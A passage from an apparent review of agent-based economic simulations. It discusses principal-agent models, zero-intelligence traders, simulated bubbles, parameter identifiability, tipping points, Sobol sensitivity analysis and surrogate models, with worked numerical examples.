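If they expect no shock, this limit is about 1.92, almost exactly the optimum. If they expect a shock of −20, it rises to 2.13, because a worker who expects low pay is easier to motivate. If they expect +20, it falls to 1.73.

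Both of Leitner and Wall's findings therefore seem to come from the same forecasting errors. Bad shocks raise the limit, so the principal can aim too high, while good shocks lower it and force a principal who was aiming at 1.9 to start again. The formula also gives about the right amount of excess effort. For a typical bad forecast based on a single shock, it implies an excess of 20% when shocks are 45% of the optimal output (the simulated average was 19–22%) and 29% when they are 65% (the simulated average was 29–32%).

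The formula can also separate the effect of bad forecasts from that of imperfect search, which the simulation combines. If a principal remembered only one shock but always chose the best share for the resulting forecast, effort under the largest shocks would average about 5% above the optimum, provided the worker kept accepting the contract. So bad forecasts alone would not reduce average effort. Imperfect search alone reduces it only slightly, since principals with full memories and small shocks reached 95–97% of the optimum. Effort falls far below the optimum only when bad forecasts keep interrupting the search.

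The result therefore depends heavily on what the principal does after an interruption. Leitner and Wall assume that the principal can tell whether an effort is possible but not how far it is from the possible range, so the principal restarts at random. A principal who lowered the target gradually until it became possible again would probably lose much less. Leitner and Wall vary how widely the principal searches, but every scenario uses hill-climbing with two random alternatives and random restarts.

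Their evidence for the Sisyphus effect is also indirect. They do not report how often principals had to restart, which would be the most direct test. They also report no run with every limit switched off, which would confirm that the program finds the optimal contract in that case.

Two of the printed formulas also make the program harder to reconstruct. The formula for choosing the share leaves out the worker's response, so on its own it would always give a share of zero. The program presumably imposes the incentive constraint separately. The condition for a global search is met after good shocks, but according to the accompanying explanation, the principal searches globally after bad ones.

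Leitner and Wall also conclude that the principal can control how often excess effort occurs but not how large it is. When shocks were 25% of the optimal output and the parties remembered one shock, widening the local search from a tenth to a third of the range raised the frequency of excess effort from 3–4% to about 8%. The principal's control is quite limited, though, because with the largest shocks the frequency stayed near 20% whatever the principal did.

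They attribute the size of the excess to the worker's information. Their experiments cannot establish this, because both parties always had equally long memories, but the worker's utility function supports the explanation. A worker on the optimal contract who expects a shock of −50 chooses an effort of about 2.4, or 27% too much, whatever the principal believes.

### Whose memory matters?

*An Agent-Based Model of Delegation Relationships With Hidden-Action* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2020) varies the two memories separately. Its principal searches the whole range of efforts each time and its functions are slightly different, so its percentages are not comparable with those above.

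| Change in memory | Final effort, small shocks | Final effort, large shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's, from one shock to five | 90.6% to 94.7% | 81.4% to 87.9% |
| Worker's, from one shock to five | 97.8% to 97.9% | 95.1% both times |

In each row the other party remembered everything. The principal's memory clearly affected average effort, while the worker's had almost no effect on it. The worker's memory did affect how much effort varied. With large shocks, the standard deviation fell from 0.195 to 0.158 of the optimum when the worker remembered five shocks instead of one.

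When Reinwald and colleagues measured utility in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, using 48 combinations of memories and shocks, the principal's utility was close to the benchmark in every case. The worker lost between about 20% and 60%, and less when the principal had a better memory. *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) found the same pattern in 12 scenarios with memories of either three shocks or all of them. A principal in these models therefore has no reason to pay for better information, even though the worker would benefit. Reinwald and colleagues had earlier concluded that principals could raise their own utility by gathering more information, but they had measured only effort.

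Reinwald and colleagues suggest that the principal, perhaps unintentionally, behaves opportunistically by shifting the losses from poor information to the worker. A simpler explanation is that the benchmark share maximises the principal's utility, so small departures from it hardly affect the principal, while any cut hurts the worker. In Reinwald and colleagues' version, with the shock again set to zero, this share is about 45%. If the principal offers less and gets 10% less effort than the optimum, the principal's utility falls by about 1% and the worker's by about 20%. If effort is 20% too low, the losses are 5% and 38%. In the 2020 version, the principal cannot aim above the optimal effort, so every mistaken target is too low.

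Reinwald and colleagues were also surprised that the worker's share fell as shocks became larger, since theory suggests that a risk-averse worker needs extra pay to accept more risk. But their worker, like Leitner and Wall's, treats the average remembered shock as certain when deciding whether to accept a contract. Larger shocks therefore do not make a contract less attractive unless they change that average, and the principal does not need to offer a premium for risk. A test of the theory's prediction would need a simulated worker who considers how widely the remembered shocks vary.

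## Why is it hard to tell which mechanism drives a simulated result?

In 1993, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked whether the continuous double auction works well because of its rules or because of the people trading. In this type of auction, which many stock exchanges use, buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and they trade when a bid meets an asking price. Vernon Smith had found in 1962 that small groups of people trading under these rules quickly reach the price at which supply equals demand, even though each knows only their own values or costs.

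In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder kept the market rules and replaced the human traders with programs. As Duffy describes it, six programs were buyers and six were sellers. In one version, every bid and asking price was a random number between 0 and 200. In the other, prices were still random, but buyers never bid more than a unit was worth to them and sellers never asked less than their cost. None of the programs remembered earlier prices or learned. Business students traded under the same rules for comparison.

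Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total they could have made.

| Traders | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random, losses barred | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

In an invented example of how profit is lost, two buyers value a unit at $100 and $60, and two sellers have costs of $40 and $80. Their total gain is largest, at $60, if the $100 buyer trades with the $40 seller and the other two stay out. If all four trade, the total is only $40, whoever trades with whom, and efficiency is 67%. Random traders who ignore losses will probably all trade eventually.

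If the program bars losses, the $60 buyer and the $80 seller can never trade with each other. The $60 buyer can still trade with the other seller, and the $80 seller with the other buyer, but the range of prices that suits both sides is much narrower than for the right pair, the other buyer and the other seller. If a random buyer and a random seller each draw a price, and the program repeats this until a bid meets an asking price, the right pair trades first three times out of four, and efficiency averages 92%.

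Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's rules explain nearly all of the result, and that human motives and abilities have an effect of "second-order magnitude at best". Their experiment has excellent internal validity in one respect. The two kinds of random trader differ only in whether they are banned from trading at a loss, so the ban must account for the 20-point difference between them, though it is less clear what the ban represents.

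### A rule of the market or a trait of the traders?

Gode and Sunder called the ban "market discipline". Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no market has such a rule. An auctioneer can stop people from bidding money they do not have. But to stop someone from bidding $70 for a unit worth $60 to them, the auctioneer would have to know that value, which traders keep private. Traders themselves refuse bad deals, and doing so is a weak form of rationality.

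On this reading, the same numbers support nearly the opposite conclusion, that behaviour raises efficiency from 78.3% to 98.7%. Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right about the label. But the trait is so modest that Gode and Sunder are still partly right, because traders in this auction do not need to learn or plan ahead to trade efficiently.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that random traders' prices converge to equilibrium. Prices vary less as a trading period goes on, because the units with the highest values and lowest costs tend to trade first, which leaves the remaining traders less room to bid. But prices scatter again when the next period starts with a full set of units. The median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for random traders barred from losses, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for simulated traders who form simple beliefs about which offers others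 will accept. Learning therefore seems to matter little for efficiency but a great deal for stable prices, so a researcher who looked at only one of these outcomes would get a misleading answer.

Another assumption, easier to overlook, is that Gode and Sunder's traders can keep drawing new random prices until someone accepts one. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this option and finds that refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient, so the market's rules matter too. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, whereas it lowers it slightly in the original set-up. An apparent programming detail can therefore reverse the estimated effect of a behavioural rule.

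### The same traders in other markets

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) kept the random traders and changed supply and demand. It tried four pairs of supply and demand curves, and average prices approached equilibrium only with the type that Gode and Sunder had used. Suppose that every seller has a cost of $50, every buyer values a unit at $100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to $50. But random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for more, so the average price has to be above equilibrium. With Gode and Sunder's more symmetrical curves, prices above and below equilibrium cancelled out.

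The match with equilibrium therefore came partly from the supply and demand curves. Cliff and Bruten also designed traders that aim for a profit margin and adjust it in response to recent bids and trades. In markets like those of Smith and of Gode and Sunder, these traders matched the human data significantly more closely than random traders did.

Normally each trade removes a unit from the market. In an experiment Duffy describes, Brewer and colleagues immediately replaced each traded unit, so supply and demand stayed the same throughout. Random traders' prices then showed no tendency to settle, while people's prices still converged and recovered from disturbances. This means random traders' prices narrow during a period because trades remove units, and people must be doing something else as well. Researchers could not see this in the original auction because both causes produced the same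 pattern.

Van Boening and Wilcox gave sellers a large cost that they pay only if they decide to trade. Suppose a seller pays $300 to open a stall. That is $30 a unit if the seller sells ten units and $100 a unit if they sell three, so whether opening is profitable depends on how many other sellers open. People achieved much lower efficiency in this market than in the standard auction, and random traders did significantly worse than people. The auction's rules alone are therefore not enough to produce the efficiency people achieved here. Something people know or work out also helps, but the comparison cannot show what.

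Simulations with random traders have also suggested new explanations for human behaviour. Experimenters had found that a price ceiling lowers prices even when it is above the equilibrium price, where in theory it should have no effect. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that researchers had thought people changed their strategies in response to such controls. Gode and Sunder then reproduced five of the seven known effects with traders who have no strategy. For example, a random seller with a cost of 60 and a maximum price of 200 asks for 130 on average, and a ceiling of 120 reduces that average to 90.

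A price ceiling has no effect on human traders if the experimenter introduces it after the market has settled, so experience evidently changes how they respond. Ladley explains that random traders work best as a test of what market rules cannot do alone, since an effect that does not appear with them must depend at least partly on strategy. An effect that random traders produce by chance may still result from strategy when people trade.

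### Bubbles without speculators

The obvious explanation for a price bubble is speculation, in which people pay more for an asset than it is worth because they hope to resell it for even more. Smith, Suchanek and Williams created bubbles in the laboratory in 1988 with an asset that pays a random dividend after each of a fixed number of periods. If the dividend averages $1 and there are 15 periods, the asset is worth $15 at the start, $14 after the first dividend and $1 in the last period. Inexperienced traders typically trade below this value at first, then push the price far above it, and the price crashes near the end.

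Duffy and Ünver (2006), in *Asset price bubbles and crashes with near-zero-intelligence traders*, reproduced this pattern with traders who have almost no strategy. Trader $i$'s asking price in period $t$ is

$$a_{i,t}=(1-\alpha)\,u_{i,t}+\alpha\,p_{t-1}$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the previous period's average price and $u_{i,t}$ is a random number between zero and $\kappa$ times the asset's current value. Bids follow a similar rule. Traders cannot spend money or sell assets that they do not have. They also become more likely to sell as the end approaches, which gives them a little foresight.

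A rough calculation shows how the rule makes a bubble. Suppose that $\kappa=4$, $\alpha=0.8$ and the "previous price" in the first period is zero, and treat the average asking price as the market price:

| Period | Asset's value | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $13 | $13.52 |
| 5 | $11 | $16.89 |
| 7 | $9 | $17.61 |
| 9 | $7 | $16.63 |
| 12 | $4 | $13.25 |
| 15 | $1 | $8.59 |

The random part of the asking price averages twice the asset's value, so it pulls the price up. Imitating the previous price delays both the rise and the later fall. This calculation leaves out the growth in the share of traders who want to sell, and that growth probably makes the crash steeper in the full model.

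Duffy and Ünver chose the parameters that brought simulated prices and trading volumes closest to those in the human markets. The simulated bubbles and crashes were comparable to the real ones, including in some subtler features. This result shows that bubbles of this shape do not require speculation. It is much weaker evidence about why people produced them, because Duffy and Ünver already knew about the human bubbles when they chose the rules and parameters. For example, they deliberately let traders offer more than the asset was worth, because no bubble could have occurred otherwise.

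### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein and Axtell judge whether researchers understand a pattern by whether they can reproduce it. Duffy phrases their question as "can you grow it?" To explain why wealth is so unequally distributed, for example, a researcher should be able to specify agents and rules that generate a similar distribution. This standard is useful against theories that never spell out how individual behaviour leads to the outcome. Epstein treats reproducing a pattern as necessary for explaining it, but does not claim that it is sufficient.

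Even if a model reproduces a pattern and its rules are right, the modeller may not know which of those rules produce the pattern. Duffy adds that modellers sometimes know the pattern itself only from casual observation.

Equifinality means that different rules or parameter values produce the same aggregate outcome. Gary Becker gave an early example in 1962, when he showed that demand curves can slope downwards even if buyers behave irrationally and partly at random. If buyers each spend a random share of $10 on apples, averaging half, they buy an average of five apples each when apples cost $1 and two and a half when they cost $2. A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore not evidence that buyers maximise anything.

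Two different rules can even produce exactly the same numbers. Take the crop market from earlier, in which every grower expects last season's price to continue. With $a=12$, $b=2$, $c=0$ and $d=1$, the price follows

$$p_t=6-\tfrac12\,p_{t-1}$$

Now suppose that in a second market growers respond three times as strongly to the price they expect ($d=3$), demand is higher ($a=20$), and four growers in nine always forecast perfectly. The price follows the same equation as in the first market, so it takes the same path if it starts at the same value, even though nobody in the first market can forecast.

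The difference would matter to a government that planned to buy three units of the crop every season. The long-run price would rise from $4 to $5 in the market without forecasters, but only to $4.60 in the market with them. The government could not tell from price data which market it was in, but it could tell from quantities, since growers sell four units a season at the equilibrium price in one market and 12 in the other.

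### Parameters that the data cannot identify

A parameter is identifiable if a given kind of data could, in principle, determine its value uniquely. Di Molfetta's (2016) master's dissertation, *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, lists four ways this can fail, taken from work by Canova and Sala. All four can occur in the crop market, including the version by Brock and Hommes in which growers can pay $C$ for a perfect forecast and $\beta$ measures how strongly they respond to differences in profit.

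| Problem | Example, if only prices are observed |
|---|---|
| Different sets of values produce the same data | The two markets above |
| A parameter has no effect on the data | If the forecast is free, half the growers use it near equilibrium whatever $\beta$ is |
| Parameters matter only in combination | Near equilibrium, prices depend on $\beta$ and $C$ only through $\beta C$ |
| A parameter has an effect, but a tiny one | With $b=2$, $d=1$ and $C=1$, raising $\beta$ from 10 to 12 changes the share of a price gap left after one season from 49.997% to 49.9995% |

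More precise data could solve only the problem in the last row. The others come from the model itself or from the kind of data the researcher chose.

Economists can often check for these problems in linear equilibrium models because equations connect the parameters to the data. In an ABM, this connection exists only in the program. As Di Molfetta notes, the function that measures the model's fit may have jumps or no minimum. Some models can also settle into different long-run states with the same parameters, depending on how they start. One country's history might then match a simulation badly even if every rule and parameter were correct.

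### Rules that act together

Suppose that a researcher has the right rules and wants to know how much each contributes. In the simplified bubble above, the asset is worth $7 in period 9 and the price is $16.63. Removing one rule at a time gives these prices:

| Highest random offer | No imitation ($\alpha=0$) | Strong imitation ($\alpha=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the asset's value | $7.00 | $8.32 |
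| Four times the asset's value | $14.00 | $16.63 |

Imitation adds $1.32 to the price when offers are low and $2.63 when they are high. High offers alone account for $7.00 of the total $9.63 overpricing, and imitation alone accounts for $1.32. The remaining $1.31 appears only when both are present, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

With two rules, a researcher can report all four prices, but a model with 20 rules has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might have a joint effect. Switching off one rule in such a model can also leave the others operating in conditions that would never occur in the full version, so the researcher may learn little about what that rule was doing there.

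### Tipping points

Effects are also hard to attribute when they appear suddenly. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2013) studied the Mark I family of models, in which firms adjust prices and production by rules of thumb and borrow when they cannot pay wages. In the paper's version, Mark I+, unemployment stays low while the central bank's interest rate is below about 2.1%. Above that rate, production collapses and almost everyone is out of work.

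Firms start to cut their borrowing only when a bank offers them a loan at more than 5%. Banks charge indebted firms more, and under the model's formula, a firm whose debt is about three times its cash reaches the 5% limit when the central bank's rate is 2.1%. The 2.1% tipping point is therefore not written into the program but depends on how much debt firms build up, which in turn depends on everything else in the economy.

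Expensive credit seems to cause the collapse, but Gualdi and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in Mark 0, a simpler model they built without interest rates. The key parameter in Mark 0 is $R$, the ratio of how fast firms hire when demand exceeds production to how fast they fire when demand falls short. In a version with no limit on debt, the economy reached full employment with $R=5/3$ and full unemployment with $R=3/5$.

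High interest rates apparently cause the collapse in Mark I+ because they make it harder for indebted firms to hire but not to fire. The same collapse could happen if firms overreacted to bad news or needed time to expand. This is another case of equifinality, and a researcher could not tell from unemployment figures alone which mechanism was responsible.

When firms go bankrupt above a debt limit, Mark 0 has a region with constant moderate unemployment and another with recurring crises, in addition to full employment and full unemployment. In the crisis region, unemployment is usually close to zero but sometimes rises sharply without any outside shock. Firms' debts rise together towards the limit. When the weakest firms fail, households lose savings and buy less, which pushes more firms over the limit. Most firms then start again with money in the bank at roughly the same time, and the next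 crisis begins to build.

The debt limit is one cause, since crises occur only if it is neither very low nor very high. The rule for sharing losses is another. In this model a healthy firm may rescue a failing one; otherwise households bear the loss. If the probability that households bear it is 81% or less, the crises disappear. Gualdi and colleagues conclude that only two of the model's nine main parameters, $R$ and the debt limit, matter for its qualitative behaviour. This seems slightly too strong, because the rule for sharing losses can remove one of the four kinds of behaviour.

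It is hard to find such a mechanism by watching a run. A run of Mark I+ with 1,000 firms and 10,000 households over 100,000 periods contains a billion household spending decisions. A program can record them all, but a researcher who traces one bankruptcy backwards will reach the firm's past prices, its customers' wages, the failures of other firms and, eventually, almost everything in the economy. Even the first failure in a crisis explains little, because without it another firm close to its limit would probably have set off the same crisis a little later.

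The length of a run can also mislead. Gualdi and colleagues explain that when the interest rate in Mark I+ was between 2.1% and 3.1%, the economies took a very long time to collapse. Average unemployment over the run was therefore moderate, which looks like a gradual effect.

*Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024) reviews further tipping points in later versions of Mark 0. A central bank that reacts too strongly to inflation and unemployment can destabilise the simulated economy. After a three-month lockdown, the economy usually recovers even if consumption has fallen by up to about half, provided productivity has fallen only mildly. After a nine-month lockdown, it recovers only from extremely mild shocks, and a slightly larger shock can cause a permanent slump.

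Bouchaud warns that the model's rules are reasonable only while the economy behaves normally, because people and governments would not keep following them in a collapse. The simulations may therefore show how a stable economy becomes unstable, but the permanent slump could occur because the model keeps applying those rules after the collapse. These results also come from closely related models by an overlapping group of researchers, so they do not show how common tipping points are in agent-based models generally.

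### Stiff and sloppy directions

Trying every combination of parameter values would let researchers find every tipping point, but it would take too long. *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models* (Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of Mark 0 with 14 parameters. Moving each parameter slightly up and slightly down from one starting point, with 20 sets of random draws, takes 560 runs, which took about 45 minutes on the team's computer. At that speed, running every combination of ten values per parameter just once would take about 15 million years. Bouchaud calls this problem the "wilderness of high dimensional spaces".

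Fortunately, most changes in the parameters hardly affect the output. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues measured this with a function $\mathcal L$, the average squared difference between the model's output before and after a small change in the parameters $\Phi$. They then calculated how $\mathcal L$ curves when two parameters change together:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial\log\Phi_i\,\partial\log\Phi_j}$$

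Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction, a way of changing several parameters at once in fixed proportions. Its eigenvalue measures how strongly the output responds to that change. A direction is "stiff" if a small move along it changes the output a lot and "sloppy" if even a large move changes the output little.

In the crop market with $c=0$ and naive growers, raising $a$, $b$ and $d$ by the same percentage is a perfectly sloppy direction, because every price stays the same. Raising $d$ while lowering $b$ is a stiff direction, because the price swings quickly get larger.

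In Mark 0, two eigenvalues stood out and the rest were around 100,000 times smaller than the largest. A researcher would therefore have to move the parameters about 316 times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest to change the output equally, and would need about 100,000 times as much data to estimate the sloppiest direction as precisely. A century of quarterly statistics provides 400 observations. The smallest eigenvalues are rough estimates, but even a large error in them would not make it practical to collect enough data.

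The stiffest directions generally pointed towards the nearest tipping point and often combined several parameters. Modellers usually test a model by changing one parameter at a time, so they can miss a collapse caused by several small changes together. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues also found that the share of money that households normally spend was a key parameter for the tipping points. Gualdi and colleagues had missed this when they explored the model by hand.

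Standard equilibrium models have the same problem. Naumann-Woleske and colleagues tested several, with between 9 and 51 parameters, and found that all were sloppy, meaning that their output was sensitive to only a few combinations of parameters. Those combinations mostly involved the size and persistence of outside shocks, while the parameters for economic behaviour usually had little influence. If this is typical, assuming equilibrium does not ensure that researchers can tell from data which behaviour matters.

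Sloppiness is convenient for forecasting, because a model can predict unemployment well even if most of its parameters are only roughly right, but it makes it hard to tell whether a behavioural rule is true. If loss aversion lay in a sloppy direction, for example, the model would fit the unemployment figures about equally well over a wide range of loss aversion values, so the good fit would not be evidence for any one of them over the others. Loss aversion might still have a large effect on wages or inequality, or on unemployment closer to a tipping point, because the stiff directions depend on the outcome and on the starting point.

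## Which methods can recover the mechanism?

The most direct way to find out what behavioural rules do is to switch them on and off, as in the simplified bubble. In another invented example, a modeller builds a market with two optional rules, one that makes traders loss averse and one that makes them copy each other (herding). The modeller runs all four combinations of the rules many times and measures how volatile the price is.

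| | Without herding | With herding |
|---|---|---|
| Without loss aversion | 10 | 13 |
| With loss aversion | 12 | 25 |

Loss aversion adds 2 to the volatility if the modeller switches it on first, but 12 if herding is already on. Herding adds 3 if it is switched on first and 13 if it is switched on second. If the rules did not affect each other, the version with both would have a volatility of 15. Its volatility is 25, and the other 10 points come from the interaction between the rules.

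Averaging over the two possible orders gives 7 for loss aversion and 8 for herding, which add up to the full increase of 15. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. It doesn't depend on the order, but only because it splits the interaction equally between the two behaviours.

The averages can also hide how much volatility would change if one behaviour were removed. A market with volatilities of 10, 17, 18 and 25 has no interaction, yet it gives the same averages of 7 and 8 as the first market. Removing loss aversion would lower volatility from 25 to 18 in this market, but from 25 to 13 in the first. Researchers who report the averages should therefore report the interaction too.

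With 20 rules there are over a million versions to run. Modellers partly avoid this by keeping their models simple. *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets* (Choi and Choi, 2026) sorts models by how varied the traders are, how closely the trading rules follow those of real exchanges, and how traders influence one another. Most models are complex in one or two of these respects and simple in the rest, partly because researchers want to isolate causes. For models that are already large, researchers need ways to learn from a sample of the possible versions.

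### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all of a model's parameters at once. The researcher draws a random value for each parameter, runs the model, repeats this many times, and calculates how much of the variance in the output $Y$ comes from each parameter $X_i$. The two usual measures are the first-order and total Sobol indices:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad S_{Ti}=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

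Here $X_{\sim i}$ means every parameter except $X_i$. The first-order index measures how much the average output changes with $X_i$ alone. The total index measures how much the output still varies, on average, when every other parameter is fixed, so it includes all of $X_i$'s interactions. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) traces the first-order index to Ilya Sobol in 1993 and the total index to Homma and Saltelli in 1996.

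Suppose that each rule in the invented market is on in half of the runs, independently of the other. The variance of the four volatilities is 34.5. Average volatility is 11.5 without loss aversion and 18.5 with it. These two averages have a variance of 12.25, or 36% of the total. The total index is calculated with herding held fixed. Loss aversion moves volatility between 10 and 12 without herding, a variance of 1, and between 13 and 25 with herding, a variance of 36. The average of these two variances is 18.5, or 54% of the total.

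| Rule | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 36% | 54% |
| Herding | 46% | 64% |

The gap of 18 percentage points in each row is the interaction. It counts towards both total indices, so they add up to more than 100%.

A total index close to zero is probably the most useful result for a large model. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), this means the parameter has no influence, so the researcher can fix it at any value in its range and concentrate on the others. A low first-order index does not justify this, because the parameter might still matter in combination with another.

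Measuring every possible interaction separately would take about 16,000 indices for a model with 14 parameters, so researchers usually calculate only the first-order and total ones. Andrea Saltelli's sampling scheme, which *SSRCA* (2025) applies to agent-based models, requires fairly little computation. The researcher draws two random lists of $N$ parameter settings, then, for each parameter, makes a copy of the first list with that parameter's values replaced by those from the second. With $n$ parameters, this requires $N(n+2)$ settings. The 14-parameter version of Mark 0, with $N=1{,}000$ and 20 sets of random draws per setting, would need 320,000 runs. At the speed that Naumann-Woleske and colleagues reported, these would take about 18 days, compared with millions of years for trying every combination of ten values per parameter.

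The indices depend on how the researcher draws the parameters as well as on the model. In the same program, turning loss aversion on in 90% of the runs instead of half lowers its first-order index from 36% to 10% and raises herding's to 84%. The indices also have no sign, so they do not show whether a rule raises or lowers volatility, and they do not describe the behaviour through which the rule affects the price.

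The standard calculations also need a special set of runs and cannot handle parameters that depend on each other, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out, though researchers have developed workarounds. Such dependence is a particular problem for behavioural rules. For example, a parameter for the strength of loss aversion has no meaning in runs where traders are not loss averse. Modellers often give it a default value in those runs, which can hide the effect of switching the rule on.

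Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, developed a method for models in which some parameters exist only when an agent makes certain decisions. In their farming model, for example, the depth of the second tillage exists only if the farmer tills twice. They replaced Sobol indices with a measure of statistical dependence that accounts for such branches and corrects for parameters active in only some runs.

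Despite the title, Pianet and colleagues' analysis leaves out the farmers' decision rules. Varying the rules' parameters would have covered the possible farming practices unevenly, so they gave each simulated farmer a dated list of operations to carry out instead. The method can therefore identify which operations affect the harvest or the loss of nitrogen from the soil, but not which decision rules lead farmers to choose them.

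### How many runs are enough?

Two versions of a simulation with random draws can give different results by chance. Suppose unemployment varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 runs, the 95% margin of error on the average is about 2 points either way, which is too wide to detect an effect of half a point. The number of runs needed for a margin of $\delta$ is roughly

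$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A margin of half a point takes over 1,500 runs. The researcher does not know $\sigma$ in advance, and it may differ from one parameter setting to the next.

Statistical model checking solves this problem by running the simulation until the estimate is precise enough. The researcher specifies what to estimate, such as the average unemployment rate at step 300, and a margin of error. The method comes from computer science, where ordinary model checking examines every state that a system can reach. An economy of thousands of agents has far too many states for that, so the statistical version samples runs instead, which means its results are not certain.

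*Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model of economic growth by Fagiolo and Dosi. Each island in the model represents a technology. Twenty agents mine the islands they know, move to more productive islands when they hear of them, or explore for new ones. Exploring reduces output now but may lead to a better technology.

When Blando and colleagues stopped all exploration at step 50, the logarithm of output soon levelled off at about 10.4. With continued exploration, it reached 22.7 by step 201. Of 11 exploration rates between 0 and 1, a rate of 0.1 produced the fastest growth. This is good evidence that exploration causes growth within the model, because they changed only the exploration rule.

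Blando and colleagues also compared values of other parameters and found a statistically significant difference in six of seven comparisons. For instance, growth was higher when news of good islands travelled further. The exception was a comparison between two settings in which news hardly travelled at all, and they suggest that the effect levels off there.

One parameter controls how far past skills carry over to new islands. Results reached the required precision only when it was set to 0 or 0.1, because at higher values they varied too much between runs. The default is 0.5, so the comparison covers only economies with much less skill transfer than in the default model.

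*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same software to this model, a much larger simulated economy with machine makers, consumer-goods firms, banks and a government. The consumer-goods firms forecast demand by switching between simple rules, much like the agents in Anufriev and Hommes's model. The study varied 12 parameters one at a time, with six values for each. It needed between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average to reach the required precision, depending on the parameter and the outcome, whereas exploratory work often uses 50 or 100.

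Six values make 15 pairs. For ten of the parameters, the table shows how many pairs led to significantly different unemployment at the end of the simulation.

| Parameter | Pairs that differed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Tax rate | 15 |
| Banks' credit requirement | 15 |
| Firms' target inventories | 15 |
| Banks' initial markup on loans | 13 |
| Speed of adjustment in adaptive forecasts | 12 |
| Strength of weak trend-following | 10 |
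| Inequality in firm size | 6 |
| Memory of how well each forecasting rule has done | 3 |
| Tendency to switch to the better rule ($\beta$) | At most 1 |
| Reluctance to change rules | At most 1 |

The weak effect of $\beta$ is surprising because in Brock and Hommes's crop market a higher $\beta$ could turn a stable price into an unstable one. Blando and colleagues suggest that firms may quickly settle into a stable mix of forecasting rules, or that the switching parameters matter only in combination. Varying one parameter at a time cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the invented market, a researcher who started with neither rule and added only loss aversion would have measured an effect of 2 and might have dismissed it.

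Blando and colleagues also mention an explanation from earlier work on the model, which is that tight credit forces firms to cut investment and production before their forecasts can make much difference. A researcher could test this by loosening credit and varying $\beta$ again. If the explanation is right, $\beta$ should then have a larger effect.

The counts do not measure the size of an effect, and they depend partly on how widely the values are spread, so a narrower range of tax rates would probably have produced fewer differences. Forecasting does matter in this model, because two parameters inside the forecasting rules clearly affected unemployment. The parameters with little effect were those that control how firms switch between rules.

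Statistical model checking removes the risk of mistaking random variation for an effect, and the computing time it needs is known. Used this way, it does not detect interactions or show how an effect arises. Blando and colleagues hope to add process mining, which searches the records of individual agents for typical sequences of decisions.

### Fast stand-ins for a slow simulation

If each run takes hours, even a well-designed set of runs may take too long. Researchers can then train a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulation's output. They run the simulation at perhaps a few hundred settings, fit the surrogate to the results, and use it to predict the output at thousands of other settings. This makes the sensitivity analysis above feasible, but the surrogate may smooth over a tipping point that falls between the settings it was trained on.

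A surrogate can also predict ordinary runs well and still be wrong about the effects of an intervention. The two crop markets have identical prices, so a surrogate fitted to those prices would be the same for both, but government purchases would raise the price by a different amount in each.

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, measured this problem in a simulated epidemic. Agents on a grid catch a disease from their neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. In some runs, a lockdown stops all transmission for a few steps.

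They trained each surrogate in two ways, once only on runs without lockdowns and once on a mixture of runs with and without them. The surrogate predicts totals, such as the number of infected agents, and the training minimises

$$E_{\iota}\Big[D\big(P^{\text{simulation}}_{\iota},\,P^{\text{surrogate}}_{\iota}\big)\Big]$$

where $\iota$ is an intervention drawn from a list that the researcher chooses, $P_\iota$ is the probability distribution of the totals under that intervention, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Dyer and colleagues then tested both versions on new runs. The table gives the error of the version with the less suitable training as a multiple of the other version's error.

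| Surrogate | Trained without lockdowns, tested on a mixture | Trained on a mixture, tested without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | 2.7 times | 4.2 times |
| Neural network | 14 times | 1.4 times |
| Equations and neural network combined | 5.5 times | 1.4 times |

In one example, a lockdown sharply reduced infections in the simulation. The combined surrogate predicted this drop if its training had included lockdowns, but otherwise it predicted a temporary increase.

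Training on interventions made the surrogates somewhat worse at predicting ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues call the loss minor, which is fair for the two surrogates with neural networks but not for the one that used only the epidemic equations. The combined surrogate did best overall.

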